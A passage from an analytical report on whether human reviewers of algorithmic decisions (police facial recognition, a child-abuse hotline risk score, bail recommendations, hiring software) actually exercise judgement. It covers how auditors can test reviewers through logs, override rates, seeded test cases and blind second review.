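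These observations give critics of human review considerable support. They come from real police work but lack a comparison group, and the software and procedures are more than seven years old.

### When the software is almost always right

Police now report far fewer wrong alerts. The Western Australian Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* reports on a trial that ran from June to October 2026. In 100 deployments, the cameras scanned 1,380,882 faces and raised 292 alerts, nine of them incorrect. The force gives the error rate as 0.00065%, which is wrong alerts as a share of all faces scanned. About 3% of the alerts were wrong, compared with at least a third in London.

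This improvement happened before any reviewer saw an alert. An officer who approved all 292 alerts without looking would have been right 97% of the time, so a high rate of correct decisions would be almost no evidence of good judgement. The force does not report how many of the nine wrong alerts officers rejected on screen and how many they discovered only after approaching someone. It lists 122 arrests, 146 registered sex offenders identified and 10 people located to check on their welfare. Even if these groups do not overlap, at least five alerts have no stated outcome.

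Reviewers had even less to correct in a smaller British trial. Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK PoC of live facial recognition* reports that immigration officers at the port of Holyhead scanned about 7,500 faces in November 2025, made two interventions and recorded no incorrect alerts.

An officer in Western Australia might work for weeks without seeing a wrong alert, as there were only nine in 100 deployments. Laboratory work suggests that errors are harder to catch when they are rare. White and colleagues cite an experiment on checking identity cards, in which people were worse at detecting impostors when only 10% of the cards were false. Software can help people detect such rare mismatches, according to *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, but it can also bias them, which makes its own errors harder to notice.

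For people walking past the cameras, the total number of wrong stops matters more than how often reviewers catch the software's errors. Officers in Western Australia stopped at most nine people because of incorrect alerts in 100 deployments, even if they caught none of the errors on screen, whereas the London police stopped 14 people in six deployments. Macnish's case for partial automation is weaker where the operator has so few errors to correct, but a poor operator also does less harm there.

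### A faulty score at a child abuse hotline

The best evidence that reviewers can correct software comes from a technical fault at Allegheny County's child abuse hotline. From August 2016, the workers who decide which calls to investigate saw a risk score from 1 to 20 that software calculated from public records. If the predicted risk that a child would have to leave home was high enough, the software marked the case for mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it. The fault, discovered later, entered zeros in place of some of the data, so some families' scores were wrong.

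De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied 11,802 calls from before and after the software's introduction and recalculated the scores that workers should have seen. Workers responded to the software. The share of calls they investigated stayed at about 45%, but after its introduction they chose more high-risk cases and fewer low-risk ones.

Workers also did not follow many of the wrong scores. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the others. When social workers visited the families, they opened a case for more than half of those whose score had been too low and 15% of the rest. Workers investigated calls that should have had a mandatory investigation at about the same rate, however low the displayed score was.

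Workers were less successful at resisting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of the cases the software marked for mandatory investigation, and 57% of those it had marked by mistake. More than half of the families marked by mistake were therefore investigated when the correct score would not have required it, though some may have warranted investigation for other reasons. Workers needed a supervisor's approval to override the software, which made overrides harder, and they may also fear missing an abused child more than troubling an innocent family.

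De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for the workers' success. The workers heard what the caller said, information the software did not have. They could look up the family's records in the county's own system, where the data were correct. They had also learned the job before the software arrived, and the researchers wonder whether newer staff would do as well.

The study strongly supports the fourth view, because the workers were experienced, handled real cases, and had independent information and the power to disagree. But the fault was in the data, and anyone who opened the right record could see the correct figures. The study is much weaker evidence about whether workers would notice a flaw in the model itself when its data were accurate.

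The researchers also treated the recalculated score as correct, although it was only another prediction. Some recalculated scores used information that changed as a case developed, such as who the suspected abuser was. An investigation can turn up such information, which could make the workers look more perceptive than they were. The researchers think this affected the scores much less than the technical fault did. The cases that social workers opened provide a separate check, but only for families they visited.

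### One judge, with and without the score

In the Dane County trial described earlier, seeing the risk score did not significantly change the judge's error rate. Ben-Michael and colleagues report that it did change some decisions. The judge's decisions matched the recommendation in 76% of cases when the judge saw it and 70% when the judge did not.

The change was clearest for the harsher recommendation. When the software recommended cash bail and the judge did not know this, the judge released 195 of 344 defendants without bail, or 57%. When the judge did know, he or she released 162 of 335, or 48%. If the judge had used the score well, these overrides should have become more accurate as they became rarer. The researchers compared how often people released against the recommendation stayed out of trouble in each group. They found no clear improvement, and concluded that the judge did not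 necessarily override the score correctly. The decisions that changed because the judge knew the recommendation seem to have included about as many mistakes as improvements.

The judge still corrected some of the software score's excessive harshness, but gained nothing from reading it. This fits Green's demand that agencies prove that people and software work better together before combining them. It goes against the claim that overrides usually add errors, which is based mainly on Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's study of a different city. Neither result can be safely generalised to other courts, and the Wisconsin figures are interim and cover only one judge.

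*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an earlier analysis of the same trial, found tentative signs that the score led to fewer unnecessarily harsh decisions for women but stricter ones for men it rated as risky. Across courts generally, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that software has had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. Judges who change few of their decisions get little help from the software, though they are not simply rubber-stamping it.

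### Overrides that add bias

Reviewers can introduce bias by choosing when to disagree with the software. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of bail in Kentucky, where judges more often overrode low and moderate risk ratings when the defendant was Black. Judges in whiter counties also followed the software more closely. Both patterns widened the racial gap in detention after the software was introduced, and an auditor who looked only at the software could have missed them. At the Allegheny hotline, by contrast, workers' willingness to follow the software did not seem to depend on a family's race or on how poor its neighbourhood was.

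Another possibility is selective adherence, in which people follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for this in experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023. Participants made decisions about teachers' jobs after seeing a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert. In the first two experiments, with 605 and 904 people, participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm's advice than the expert's. The second experiment also varied whether the advice matched an ethnic stereotype, and participants were more likely to follow advice that did, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert.

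The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, did not show the selective pattern. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest had made officials more alert to discrimination. If they are right, an audit held soon after a scandal could make reviewers look fairer than they will be a few years later. The civil servants also knew they were answering a survey, where avoiding a stereotype had no downside.

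In the 2025 experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, described earlier, professionals from Italy and Germany followed unfair recommendations as readily as fair ones, so their oversight did not prevent the software from discriminating. Fairer software led to less gender bias, although participants' own prejudices still affected the results. This supports Green's argument that an organisation should fix discriminatory software instead of relying on reviewers to notice it. The decisions had no real consequences for applicants, but participants also faced less pressure than a real employer's targets might create.

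### Why reviewers catch some errors and not others

Reviewers help most when their errors differ from the software's. Suppose a reviewer would mistake 5% of randomly chosen pairs of strangers for the same person. If the software wrongly matched 100 random pairs, the reviewer would let five through. But software tends to confuse people who look alike, and the reviewer will too. If the reviewer accepts 25% of lookalikes, as Howard's volunteers did when pairs were labelled "same person", 25 wrong matches get through. Howard and colleagues suggest developing software whose mistakes are easier for people to see, whereas most developers try only to reduce the number of mistakes.

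New information helps reviewers more than a second look at the same pictures. In London, the identity check on the street caught all 14 wrong matches that had passed the visual check, because a document or fingerprint does not depend on how similar two faces are. The hotline workers also got new information by talking with callers.

Reviewers often can't get independent information without harming someone, and sometimes it comes too late. The London police got theirs by stopping innocent people, and a bail judge has to decide before anyone can know whether the prediction was right. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that most research on automation bias concerns tasks whose answer people could in principle find out, such as diagnosing a cockpit fault. In forecasting, researchers more often find algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject software after seeing it make mistakes. An auditor should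 therefore expect some reviewers to trust the software too much and others too little, depending on the work.

Expertise helps if it is relevant to the error. Facial examiners are better at rejecting a lookalike, but the experiment doesn't show that they would find more of the people the software ranked too low to list. Knowing a neighbourhood may help a caseworker understand a family, or it may lead them to wrongly override the software because of a stereotype. Haste makes review worse because it leaves less time to find information the software did not use.

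Current language models can justify a recommendation in fluent prose, which could help or mislead reviewers. An explanation could expose the software's mistake. The Allegheny software displayed only a number, and workers might have noticed the fault sooner if they had seen the zeros behind it. But De-Arteaga and colleagues also warn that workers might have trusted a summary of the data and stopped checking the original records. Persuasive prose makes such trust more likely. Clinicians, for example, chose worse antidepressants after reading a clear explanation of a wrong recommendation. If a model also summarised the calls, and workers read only the summaries, they would lose the independent information that had helped them resist the wrong scores.

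## What records can show about whether anyone judged

Researchers were able to measure how Allegheny County's hotline workers responded to wrong scores because they could recalculate the scores afterwards. Auditors can rarely do this. They usually work from the policies, training records, interviews, demonstrations, logs and case files that an organisation keeps or agrees to provide. This evidence can prove that reviewers had no real chance to judge, and sometimes that they missed most of the software's errors, but it is much weaker proof that they judged well.

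### Six kinds of evidence

| Evidence | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Policies | Who may decide, and what they are supposed to check | Whether anyone follows the policy |
| Training records | Who attended a course, when, and what it covered | Whether they can now spot a wrong recommendation |
| Interviews | How reviewers understand the job, and pressures that no document mentions | What they did in a particular case |
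| Demonstrations | What appears on the screen, and whether the controls work | How reviewers behave when they are tired and nobody is watching |
| Logs | Who decided what, and when | What the reviewer looked at or thought about |
| Case files | What information was on file, and the recorded reason | Whether that reason led to the decision |

A policy is useful mainly because it gives the auditor something definite to check. NYPD's *Facial Recognition* (2026), the policy that New York's police must publish by law, describes comparing a suspect's picture with a gallery of arrest and parole photographs. The Legal Aid Society (2025) quotes an earlier version, under which staff could search other images only if one of three senior officials approved it, in a specific case and for a reason they could state. An auditor can list every search outside the gallery and look for the approval. If it is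 missing, somebody probably broke the rule, but finding it doesn't tell the auditor how long the official considered the request.

In interviews, people tend to describe what they normally do or what the manual tells them to do, so it helps to ask a reviewer about the last recommendation they rejected and then look up the case. Demonstrations let the auditor watch the work, but the organisation has probably picked the person doing it, and that person knows they are being watched.

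Auditors often learn most when two kinds of evidence conflict. Suppose a policy requires a supervisor to approve every face match, and the log shows 40 approvals from one supervisor's account on a day when the staff rota lists her as on holiday. Neither record looks odd alone, but together they suggest that a colleague was using her password or that she was approving matches while on holiday.

Case files may contain similar clues. If 900 of 1,000 files give the same reason in the same words, the reviewers probably pasted it in. Varied wording used to be slightly better evidence of thought, but a language model can now write a different, plausible reason for every file. An auditor should therefore ask who or what drafted the reasons, and whether the system keeps the earlier drafts.

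### What a signature proves

Financial auditors have struggled with the same problem for years. In many companies, a senior manager looks over the monthly figures, asks about anything strange and signs. Investors rely on such reviews to keep errors out of the accounts. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of American listed companies, calls these reviews management review controls. Its *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013) warns that checking for a sign-off gives "little or no evidence by itself" that the review works.

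In their 2010 inspections, PCAOB inspectors looked at 309 audits by eight large firms. In 46 of them, or 15%, the firm had too little evidence for its opinion on the company's internal controls, and later inspections found similar levels of failure. Poor testing of managers' reviews was a common fault. The 15% refers to gaps in the auditors' evidence and does not show how many companies had false accounts. Management review controls were still causing difficulties in 2020, when *Perspectives on Management Review Controls* (Fogarty, Beasley and Prawitt, 2020) examined them.

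The auditor should find out what the reviewer expected to see, how large a difference would make them ask a question, and what they did about the answer, rather than look for a signature. In the PCAOB's example, a company has four branches. Each month, every branch's financial controller compares expenses such as wages with last year's figures and with the forecast, investigates any difference above a set threshold, and discusses the results with the chief financial officer. The auditor considers whether last year's figures are a sensible guide and whether the threshold is low enough. For a selection of months, the auditor then repeats the comparison using the information the controller had, and checks whether the same differences stand out. Auditors call this reperformance. The auditor also observes some of the discussions, or reads records of them, to find out what the company decided and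 whether it corrected anything.

Suppose one branch spent $100,000 on wages last June and $130,000 this June. With a threshold of 10%, the controller should have asked why. The file should contain the question, the answer (six temporary staff, perhaps) and something to support it, such as their contracts. With a threshold of 50%, the controller had no reason to ask, so the review would be almost useless even though the signature was genuine.

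A supervisor who approves face matches can work the same way. The expectation comes from evidence that predates the search, such as a witness's description of the suspect's age and height. The force decides in advance how large a discrepancy requires a query, and the supervisor records the outcome of each query. In the Williams case, the eight-inch difference in height would have triggered a query under almost any such rule. A benefits office could do something similar with a claimant's previous payslips. If the software reports wages three times as high as last month's, the caseworker has to find out why before stopping the payment.

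The PCAOB also considers how precise a review is. A manager who examines revenue by branch will notice more than one who sees only the company's total. A team leader who looks only at the month's override rate may believe they are supervising decisions, but they would not notice that one claimant's file contains another person's wages.

The auditor also has to test any computer-generated list or report the reviewer relies on. PCAOB inspectors found that some firms had not checked the queries used to extract the data. For example, a supervisor might approve every face match on a daily list. If the query that produces the list leaves out a second unit's searches, the supervisor can review the list perfectly and still miss all of those searches.

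Under another PCAOB rule, an auditor can't conclude that a control works just because the accounts contained no errors, since there may have been nothing for it to catch. By the same reasoning, Essex Police's 173 alerts without a false match don't show whether its operators would have caught one. Test results also go out of date. If an auditor tests a high-risk control in June and reports on it in December, just asking whether anything has changed is not enough. A new version of the software or a doubled workload would be a good reason to test a reviewer again.

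Reperformance works less well for a face match than for a wage bill. An accountant can check a wage bill against contracts and bank statements. An auditor who compares two photographs may mistake a lookalike for the same person, just as the operator did, so their agreement shows that the operator did a normal check but not that the match was right.

The photographs must also still exist. Essex Police deletes its footage within 31 days, which is good for privacy but means an auditor can't repeat the operators' comparisons three months later. A force could keep both photographs from a small random sample of alerts and strictly limit who may open them. Some people's faces would then stay on file only because software once flagged them, but without such a sample nobody can check the operators' work later.

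### Reading the clock

Most logs record when a recommendation arrived and when the reviewer decided, which is enough for a first estimate of the time available for each decision. An operator who dealt with 480 alerts in an eight-hour shift had an average of one minute for each without breaks, or 52.5 seconds with an hour of breaks.

As in the benefits office, the auditor can compare this average with the measured time for a careful check. If that is three minutes, the operator could have carefully checked at most 160 of the 480 alerts. The auditor can work this out without seeing the alerts or knowing which were right.

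But very different ways of working can produce the same average. Suppose the operator spent 15 seconds on each of 400 alerts, which takes 100 minutes. That would have left 380 minutes for the other 80, or nearly five minutes each. The operator may have sensibly saved time for the hard ones, in which case the slow decisions should mostly involve blurred pictures or low scores. If not, the auditor should ask the operator how they chose which alerts to spend longer on.

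Short review times are more informative than long ones. If a claim stays open for ten minutes, the caseworker may have read it carefully or may have been away from her desk. If she approved a claim with six documents in two seconds, she can't have read them then, though she may have read them earlier on paper or in another program. The auditor should rule that out before accusing anyone of rubber-stamping. Dozens of approvals with the same timestamp usually mean that the software has a button for approving cases in bulk, in which case the auditor should find out who asked for it.

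Some systems also record which documents a reviewer opened. If nobody opened the payslips in 95% of claims, nobody checked the wages in those claims. Once caseworkers know that this is tracked, though, they can open every payslip without reading it. An employer could also record keystrokes or eye movements, but that would put the reviewers under surveillance and still not show what they were thinking.

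### Reading the overrides

To interpret an override count, the auditor needs to know how many recommendations were wrong. Suppose software makes 10,000 recommendations, 5% of them wrong, and reviewers override 60. There were 500 errors. Even if every override was right, the reviewers caught only 60 of the 500, or 12%, and approved at least 440 wrong recommendations. If half of the overrides were right, they caught 6%. In general,

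largest possible share of errors caught = overrides ÷ (recommendations × error rate),

up to a maximum of 100%.

The 5% error rate can't come from the log, so the auditor has to check a random sample of recommendations, including approved ones, against independent evidence. If a sample of 400 contains 20 errors, the true error rate probably lies between about 3.3% and 7.6%, so the most the reviewers could have caught is between 8% and 18% of the errors. Even at 18%, they would have missed more than four errors in five.

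An auditor cannot interpret 60 overrides without knowing the software's error rate. If the software was wrong in only 0.5% of cases, it made 50 errors, and the 60 overrides could have corrected them all.

A high override rate does not prove that reviewers are any good either. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 recommendations were wrong and reviewers overrode 500. The log would look the same whether they had found every error or chosen at random. If they chose at random, about 25 of the overrides would correct an error and 475 would replace a right answer with a wrong one. Together with the 475 errors they missed, that makes about 950 wrong decisions, almost twice as many as if they had approved everything.

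If operators override 2,000 alerts, an auditor can tell from the log that at least 1,500 of those overrides were mistakes. Whether that matters depends on how much harm the mistakes do. Wrongly dismissing a correct alert about a minor offence does less harm than sending officers after the wrong person.

Differences between reviewers can be revealing even when nobody knows the right answers. Suppose an office randomly assigns 1,000 cases to each of ten caseworkers. Nine of them override about 10 recommendations each, and the tenth overrides 120. Chance can't explain that gap. Either the nine accept too many recommendations or the tenth overrides too many, or both, and claimants' results depend on which caseworker gets their file. The log shows that the office is inconsistent, but not who is right. If caseworkers specialise, the log doesn't show even inconsistency, because the tenth may get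 the difficult cases.

After an embarrassing audit, a manager might tell staff to override at least 5% of recommendations. Caseworkers under pressure could meet this target with little thought. They could reject small claims that nobody will appeal, or make a trivial change, such as moving a payment date, that the system counts as an override. They could reject a recommendation and have a colleague restore it the next day. Once they reached 5%, they would have no reason to look for further errors. An auditor might notice that overrides bunch at the end of the month, or that other staff reverse an unusual number of them. Override rates are more useful for choosing which cases to examine than for measuring anyone's performance.

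### What recent audits looked at

Several recent audits collected evidence about whether review took place, who was in charge of it and what rules applied. Published accounts of these audits give no figure for how accurate the reviewers were.

| Audit | Examined | Found | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York inspector general, November 2026 | Police policy, training, oversight and records of face searches | Many searches without a supervisor's review | How many matches were wrong, and how many of those supervisors caught |
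| ICO audits of British police forces, up to 2026 | Governance and use of personal data | Many procedures to improve, including senior oversight | How often operators accept a wrong match |
| ICO work on recruitment, 2025–26 | Employers' accounts of how they use software to hire | Often no meaningful human involvement | Whether recruiters who did take part chose well |

The New York report came out on 17 November 2026. According to The Chief, the police inspector general found that the NYPD largely complied with the Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act, a 2020 city law that requires it to publish its surveillance policies, but had gaps in training, oversight and record keeping. NYPD rules require a colleague to check each face match and a supervisor to approve it before detectives receive it. In 2025, about a third of the Intelligence Division's searches went ahead without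 the supervisor's review.

The number of searches without review is less certain than the proportion, so the proportion is safer to use. CaraComp's *Biometrics* (2026) gives about 8,700 Intelligence Division searches without review, but attributes the year's total of roughly 26,000 searches to the Facial Identification Section. CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Systems* (2026), published five days earlier, attributes the 26,000 to the Intelligence Division. The earlier version fits these figures better, since 8,700 is about a third of 26,000. If the 26,000 belongs to the Facial Identification Section, the 8,700 may have been calculated from the wrong total.

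A missing review is strong evidence that nobody with the required authority took responsibility for the result. The match that led police to Trevis Williams came from the Intelligence Division. An unreviewed match may still be right, however, and a supervisor's approval of the other two thirds proves little about whether the supervisor exercised judgement. The inspector general's office could learn more by counting how often supervisors sent a match back. It could also compare reviewed and unreviewed matches to see which were right more often, as long as the two groups contained similar cases.

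Investigators also reportedly ran searches using public photographs of well-known people instead of the suspect's, which NYPD policy forbids. Someone would have to look at the images to detect this, because the times and user names in a log would not show it.

Winson reports that the five British police forces accepted all 107 of the ICO's recommendations in full or in part. The ICO made another 29 to the Metropolitan Police. It also told forces to check that their systems are accurate and to reduce the risk of bias, which left the forces to do the measuring.

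These totals are a poor guide to how well a force reviews its matches. A recommendation to reword a notice counts as much as one to retrain every operator, and the force with the most recommendations may just have had the most thorough auditors.

Newer methods will be harder to audit from records. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* mentions trials of operator-initiated facial recognition, in which an officer stops someone in the street and compares their face with a watchlist. The officer chooses whom to check as well as what to do about the result. The log will record the people the officer checked but not those the officer looked at and let pass, so the log alone can't show whether the choice was fair.

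Britain's police inspectorate also reported on retrospective searches in November 2026. These searches are well suited to testing reviewers' accuracy. A force can keep the image the investigator submitted, the list of candidates and the investigator's choice, and give the same list to several trained examiners who don't know that choice. Later evidence such as fingerprints will sometimes also settle who the person was. An inspection that only confirmed that each search had a lawful purpose and an authorised user would not test accuracy.

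The ICO found that employers often overstated their recruiters' part in decisions, so an organisation's own description of its system is weak evidence. Auditors can sometimes establish from records that nobody was involved. If 1,000 people apply, the software ranks them and the recruiter opens only the top 50 applications, no person has considered the other 950, and a log of opened files would prove it. Finding out whether the recruiter chose well among the 50 is much harder, partly because job performance can be observed only for the applicants who were hired (the selective labels problem).

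### Who lets the auditor in

Auditors' findings depend heavily on what they are allowed to see. When an audit requires consent, as the ICO's did in Essex, organisations that expect to do badly have good reason to refuse, so those that agree are probably better than average. But staff may speak more openly to an auditor their managers have invited. The ICO can also legally compel an audit, and organisations that know this may be more willing to agree to one.

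The audited body may also influence the scope. Computer Weekly's *ICO publishes summary of police facial recognition audit* reports that the ICO agreed the scope of its South Wales and Gwent audit with the two forces. Auditors need to learn what a force does before they can decide what to examine, so agreeing the scope is not improper in itself. But a force that knows its operators are overworked could steer the auditors towards its data retention schedule instead. A published audit should therefore list what the auditor asked to examine but did not get.

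An audit's timing can unintentionally narrow what it covers. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) explains that Leicestershire Police was not using live facial recognition at the time of its audit, so the auditors examined only retrospective searches. Essex had already paused its live deployments. While a system is switched off, auditors can read its procedures and old logs but can't watch an operator at work.

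New York's inspector general has had more trouble than the ICO. In a 2022 review, the inspector general was unable to audit the NYPD's facial recognition processes, according to Biometric Update's *NYPD uses obtuse language to avoid revealing what surveillance biometrics it deploys*. The review found that the NYPD's policy largely complied with the POST Act but gave minimal information about how the police used the technology. The NYPD rejected 14 of the inspector general's 15 recommendations about the Act, including two on how it used and audited facial recognition, according to the Daily Dot. The inspector general seems to have had better access to records by 2026, having found that a third of the Intelligence Division's searches lacked review. The NYPD has said only that it is reviewing the new report, which makes 17 recommendations.

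Auditors can also be too close to the people they audit. PCAOB treats staff who test a control as less objective if they report to the person who runs it, and limits how far an outside auditor may rely on their work. A police force's internal auditors are in that position if they answer to the officer responsible for the cameras. Outside auditors can have ties too. New York University's Policing Project audited the Seattle police's Real Time Crime Center, where staff monitor surveillance cameras, and Seattle's police chief had sat on the project's board until resigning from it. *Long-Awaited Report Recommends Limits on Real Time Crime Center* (Barnett, 2026) reports that the audit nevertheless recommended requiring investigators to get a warrant before they search the footage.

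The choice of cases matters at least as much as the choice of auditor. If a force picks 30 files for the auditor to read, it will probably leave out its worst ones. An auditor can avoid this by drawing 30 at random from the log, but has to confirm that the log is complete, for instance by checking that it includes every arrest that began with a face match.

In November 2026, the British government proposed a new watchdog for police use of facial recognition, following a public consultation. The existing Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner responded on 17 November with *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026). A new watchdog would add little to the ICO's audits if it could visit only by invitation and read only policies. To find out whether operators exercise judgement, it would need the power to draw its own sample from a force's logs, sit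 beside operators at short notice and slip test cases with known answers into their work. It would also need a budget and appointments that do not depend on the Home Office, the ministry responsible for the police.

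## How to test whether reviewers are reliable

To measure how often reviewers are right, an auditor needs cases with known answers. Airports and forensic laboratories create such cases and slip them into ordinary work. When nobody knows the answer, an auditor can still give the same file to several reviewers to see whether they agree, or hide the software's recommendation from some of them to see how much it influences their decisions.

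### What to count

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats review as a signal detection task in which the signal is an error by the software. In the earlier example, where volunteers judged labelled pairs of faces, the signal was a true match. Here, a reviewer can fail by approving a wrong recommendation (a miss) or by overriding a right one (a needless override).

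Sensitivity (d′) and the criterion are calculated with the same formulas as before, but *H* is now the share of wrong recommendations that a reviewer overrides, and *F* is the share of right recommendations they override. The criterion describes how much evidence of a mistake the reviewer wants before overriding.

Suppose 5% of recommendations are wrong. Reviewer A overrides 80% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones, while reviewer B overrides 6% and 2%. A is right in 0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.90 = 89.5% of cases, and B in 0.05 × 0.06 + 0.95 × 0.98 = 93.4%. The table also includes a reviewer who approves every recommendation without reading it.

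| | A | B | Approves everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| d′ | 2.1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Correct decisions | 89.5% | 93.4% | 95% |
| Misses per 1,000 recommendations | 10 | 47 | 50 |
| Needless overrides per 1,000 | 95 | 19 | 0 |

If reviewers are ranked by accuracy alone, the person who never looks comes first, then B, then A, even though A is much better than B at telling wrong recommendations from right ones.

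Whether an organisation should prefer A or B depends on how much harm each type of error does. A makes 37 fewer misses than B but 76 more needless overrides, so A does less harm if a miss is more than about twice as bad as a needless override (76 ÷ 37). A does less harm than approving everything if a miss is more than 2.4 times as bad (95 ÷ 40). B does less harm than approving everything only if a miss is more than 6.3 times as bad (19 ÷ 3), and at that ratio A does less harm than B, so B is never the best of the three options. In a benefits office, where a miss may cut off a family's income and a needless override may take half an hour of a colleague's time, A is clearly the better reviewer.

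A could still be too quick to override. To do the least harm, a reviewer should override when the evidence is at least this many times likelier if the recommendation is wrong than if it is right:

(share right ÷ share wrong) × (harm of a needless override ÷ harm of a miss).

If 5% of recommendations are wrong, and accepting a wrong one does as much harm as rejecting a right one, the best criterion is to reject a recommendation only when the evidence is at least 19 times as likely if it is wrong as if it is right. If accepting a wrong one is ten times as harmful, that ratio falls to 1.9. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes over-reliance as a criterion too lenient for the stakes, and reflexive suspicion as one too strict.

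Problems with sensitivity and problems with the criterion need different remedies. A reviewer with low sensitivity (d′) may need clearer pictures, more time or practice. If d′ is good but the reviewer rarely overrides anything, the problem may be the criterion, and the reviewer may only need their manager to stop penalising overrides. Benk and Miller (2026) use the same distinction to study how interface design changes the evidence people demand.

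Reviewers who are suspicious of everything will score well on a test that counts only the errors caught, so the test also needs to include correct recommendations, some of which look odd. Small tests also need a correction, because a reviewer who catches ten errors out of ten has an *H* of 100%, which makes d′ infinite. The usual correction adds half a case to the number caught and one to the total, which gives 10.5 ÷ 11, or 95%.

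### Weapons that are not in the bag

Many airports test their X-ray screeners by placing seeded cases, which are test cases with known answers, among the real ones. A system called threat image projection adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. If the screener presses the alarm button, the system immediately reveals that the item was artificial, and the screener examines the bag again without it. Otherwise the system records a miss.

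*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The system aimed to add an item to 2.9% of bags. To see whether the scores reflected skill or luck, the researchers repeatedly split each screener's results into two random halves and checked whether those who did well on one half also did well on the other. They used this to estimate the scores' consistency, which is the share of the variation between screeners' scores that comes from real differences between screeners.

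In the first half-year, 93 images per screener gave a consistency of 0.7, which is enough for comparing groups. By the last half-year, reaching 0.7 took 189 images, because most screeners now found nearly all the items and their scores had become too similar to rank with fewer. The screeners may have improved or learned to recognise the pictures. Making a test *k* times as long raises its consistency from *r* to *kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), so doubling the length of a test with a consistency of 0.7 raises its consistency to 0.82.

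The airport also ran nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found 79% of the items. Each additional standard deviation in a screener's score on the projected images was associated with nearly half again higher odds of finding the real item. But screeners found a larger share of projected items than of real ones, so someone who finds 90% of projected weapons will probably find less than 90% of real ones. At another airport, screeners thought about a third of the projected images looked unrealistic.

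The system in this study inserted only threats, so it could not measure false alarms. Screeners also reject bags for legitimate reasons, such as too much liquid, and the records did not separate these rejections from mistakes. Without a false alarm rate, an auditor cannot calculate d′. Some airports solve this problem by showing screeners pictures of complete bags, some with weapons and some without.

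These screeners searched the images themselves, on machines without automated explosive detection. When reviewers check software's output instead, the seeded cases have to contain the kind of mistake the software makes. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a conceptual paper on software security, suggests checking this by dividing the reviewer's miss rate on the software's own errors by the miss rate on errors someone else made up. If a reviewer misses 30% of the software's wrong face matches but only 10% of the auditor's made-up ones, the ratio is 3, and the auditor's cases are much too easy.

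### Invented crimes in Houston

The Houston Forensic Science Center, which mainly serves the city's police, tests its analysts with invented cases. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how quality staff who work separately from the analysts make up a suspect, an address and an offence. They prepare evidence, such as blood with a known alcohol concentration, and submit it through the police property room. The analyst handles it like any other case. Laboratories usually test analysts openly, but a national study in 1977 suggested that analysts made more errors of both kinds when they did not know a sample was a test.

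By the end of 2018 the analysts had completed 901 test cases, all satisfactorily. They had recognised 51 as tests, or about 6% of the 861 that remain after excluding 40 repeat firearms examinations that the examiners knew about. The share was 11% for drug samples. Analysts noticed fingerprints on parts of a crowbar that nobody would normally hold. They also noticed handwriting that was too neat for a police officer, so quality staff began writing with their other hand. One examiner correctly suspected a test because a gun "smelled familiar", although she had never examined it. The laboratory also offered a gift card for spotting a test and charged a dollar for a wrong guess. This helped it improve the cases, but made analysts look harder for tests.

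Whether a reviewer has a perfect record depends on what counts as an error. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports on 51 firearms cases in which examiners never matched items from different guns or ruled out a true match. But they answered "inconclusive", which the laboratory accepts if the evidence is poor, in 225 of the 529 comparisons that had a definite right answer, or 43% (the published figure of 40.3% includes items unfit for comparison in the total). The share was 31% when the items came from the same gun and 74% when they did not. An operator could also avoid errors on a test by answering "unsure", so an auditor should count those answers separately and find out whether police stop people after an "unsure" answer.

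Blind tests measure the whole process, not just the analyst. One test in Houston showed that a supervisor and an analyst had both missed a ticked box requesting fingerprint work. But two examiners there have to agree on every firearms conclusion, so blind tests of firearms work can't show how good either examiner would be alone.

The method is also demanding. Hundl and colleagues think a programme needs at least two full-time staff. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* describes case managers, who stand between the analysts and the people requesting tests, as essential. If investigators phoned a face-matching unit directly about each search, its staff could easily spot an invented request. The difficulty of the test cases also matters. CSAFE (2025), an American centre for forensic statistics, describes a two-year programme in which Houston placed 376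 fingerprints in 144 blind cases. Researchers then measured the quality of the prints to see whether it affected examiners' conclusions. A face-matching unit could measure the quality of its images too, so that good results on sharp photographs don't hide poor results on blurred ones.

### A second opinion

In blind second review, another person judges the same case without knowing the first person's answer. When Houston's firearms examiners did this in 40 cases, they reached different conclusions in eight. They discussed these and agreed on an answer every time, so an auditor who saw only the final reports would have found no disagreement.

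Raw agreement can look impressive by chance. Two reviewers who each approve a random 95% of recommendations will agree in 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, of cases. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the most there could be:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

For these two reviewers kappa is 0. If they agreed in 96% of cases, it would be about 0.58.

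Reviewers can agree with each other and still be wrong. *Beyond accuracy* illustrates this with software. It used eight configurations of one language model to sort 1,200 parliamentary questions by topic. For 191 questions, all eight chose the same topic, but the human coders had chosen a different one. Reviewers who attended the same course may also share mistakes.

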